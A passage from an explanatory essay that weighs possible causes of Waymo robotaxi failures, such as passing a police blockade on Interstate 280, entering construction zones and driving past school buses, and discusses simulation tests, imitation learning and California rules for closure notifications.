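Waymo reports that its cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the ramp closure signs, so perception was at least part of the problem. A perception failure cannot explain the flood recall, because the cars had detected the water. On Interstate 280, the Waymo must have detected the patrol cars as obstacles, since it did not hit them. But the video cannot show whether the software had identified them as police cars, or had identified that they were closing the road.

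Wrong priorities explain some of the other failures better. The school-bus case is the clearest example, because Waymo traced the mistake to specific parts of the software. For the construction zones, the company told NHTSA that its software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had not recognised the zones, which leaves unclear which cause applied to which car. Slade's account fits the first explanation, since his car tried to change lanes before it drove through the cones. Seven cars entered construction zones on a single day, which suggests a systematic weakness rather than random sensor faults.

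A shortage of training examples could cause either kind of error. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) attributes the problems to new situations that the cars "have no script to handle". That explanation is more convincing for a traffic break than for coned-off lanes, because by June Waymo had at least 13 incidents with coned-off lanes to learn from. Those were evidently not enough, but the public doesn't know how many other examples Waymo had or how it used them.

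Hogan's explanation is closest to a lack of general knowledge. Hogan calls driving a "social behavior" and says software cannot always interpret something new. This explanation fits the blockade well, but so does a missing rule. More knowledge might not have solved the problem, since Manalu and colleagues found that what a driving model writes about a scene often has little effect on its path.

Engineers could distinguish between these explanations by replaying the incident in simulation. They could first give the software correct labels for the patrol cars and their lights. If the simulated car then stayed in line, the original error was probably in perception. If it still tried to pass, they could tell the software explicitly that the road was closed. If the car then stayed in line, the software would have failed to infer the closure from the police cars. If it still tried to pass, the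 problem would be in planning. Waymo can run these tests, but outsiders do not have the software or the recordings.

The public also doesn't know how many closed lanes Waymos encounter. Eight closed-lane incidents in 37 days could be a high failure rate if the cars seldom came across them, or a low one if they passed thousands correctly. The fleet has also grown, so the number of incidents could rise even if each car were getting better.

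### People and unusual scenes

Hogan believes that any other driver would have stayed behind the patrol car. Most probably would have, but Hogan's experience cannot show how many. People also drive into floodwater and past stopped school buses. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass the buses illegally before it decided on a recall. In a traffic break, police weave across the lanes, which makes it physically difficult to pass, so they do not rely entirely on drivers' understanding.

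None of the incidents shows that a system modelled on people would have done better, because they involved only Waymo's software. Imitation learning might have helped, since nearly all the recorded drivers would have stopped. But most would have stopped because the car in front had. If a blockade holds back 200 cars on a five-lane freeway, only the five drivers at the front, or 2.5%, have to respond directly to the police. A network could learn from the other 195 to join a queue without learning how to respond to the police.

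A model built on human mechanisms would have its own difficulties. AIBA would need a class for patrol cars and a way to represent their authority. Kolekar and colleagues' risk field would assign little risk to the empty road. Models that reason in words may have learned what a traffic break is, but they would have to apply that knowledge in time.

A machine can also be told about a closure instead of inferring it from the scene. Waymo's summer remedy included better ways to identify planned construction zones in advance. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules under which emergency officials can notify manufacturers that an area is closed to driverless cars, and any car already inside must leave. That could work well for a fire that blocks several streets for hours. It is less suited to a traffic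 break, because officers may set one up within minutes and it moves along the road. The highway patrol had not contacted Waymo before the blockade on Interstate 280, and its officers improvised when the car tried to pass.
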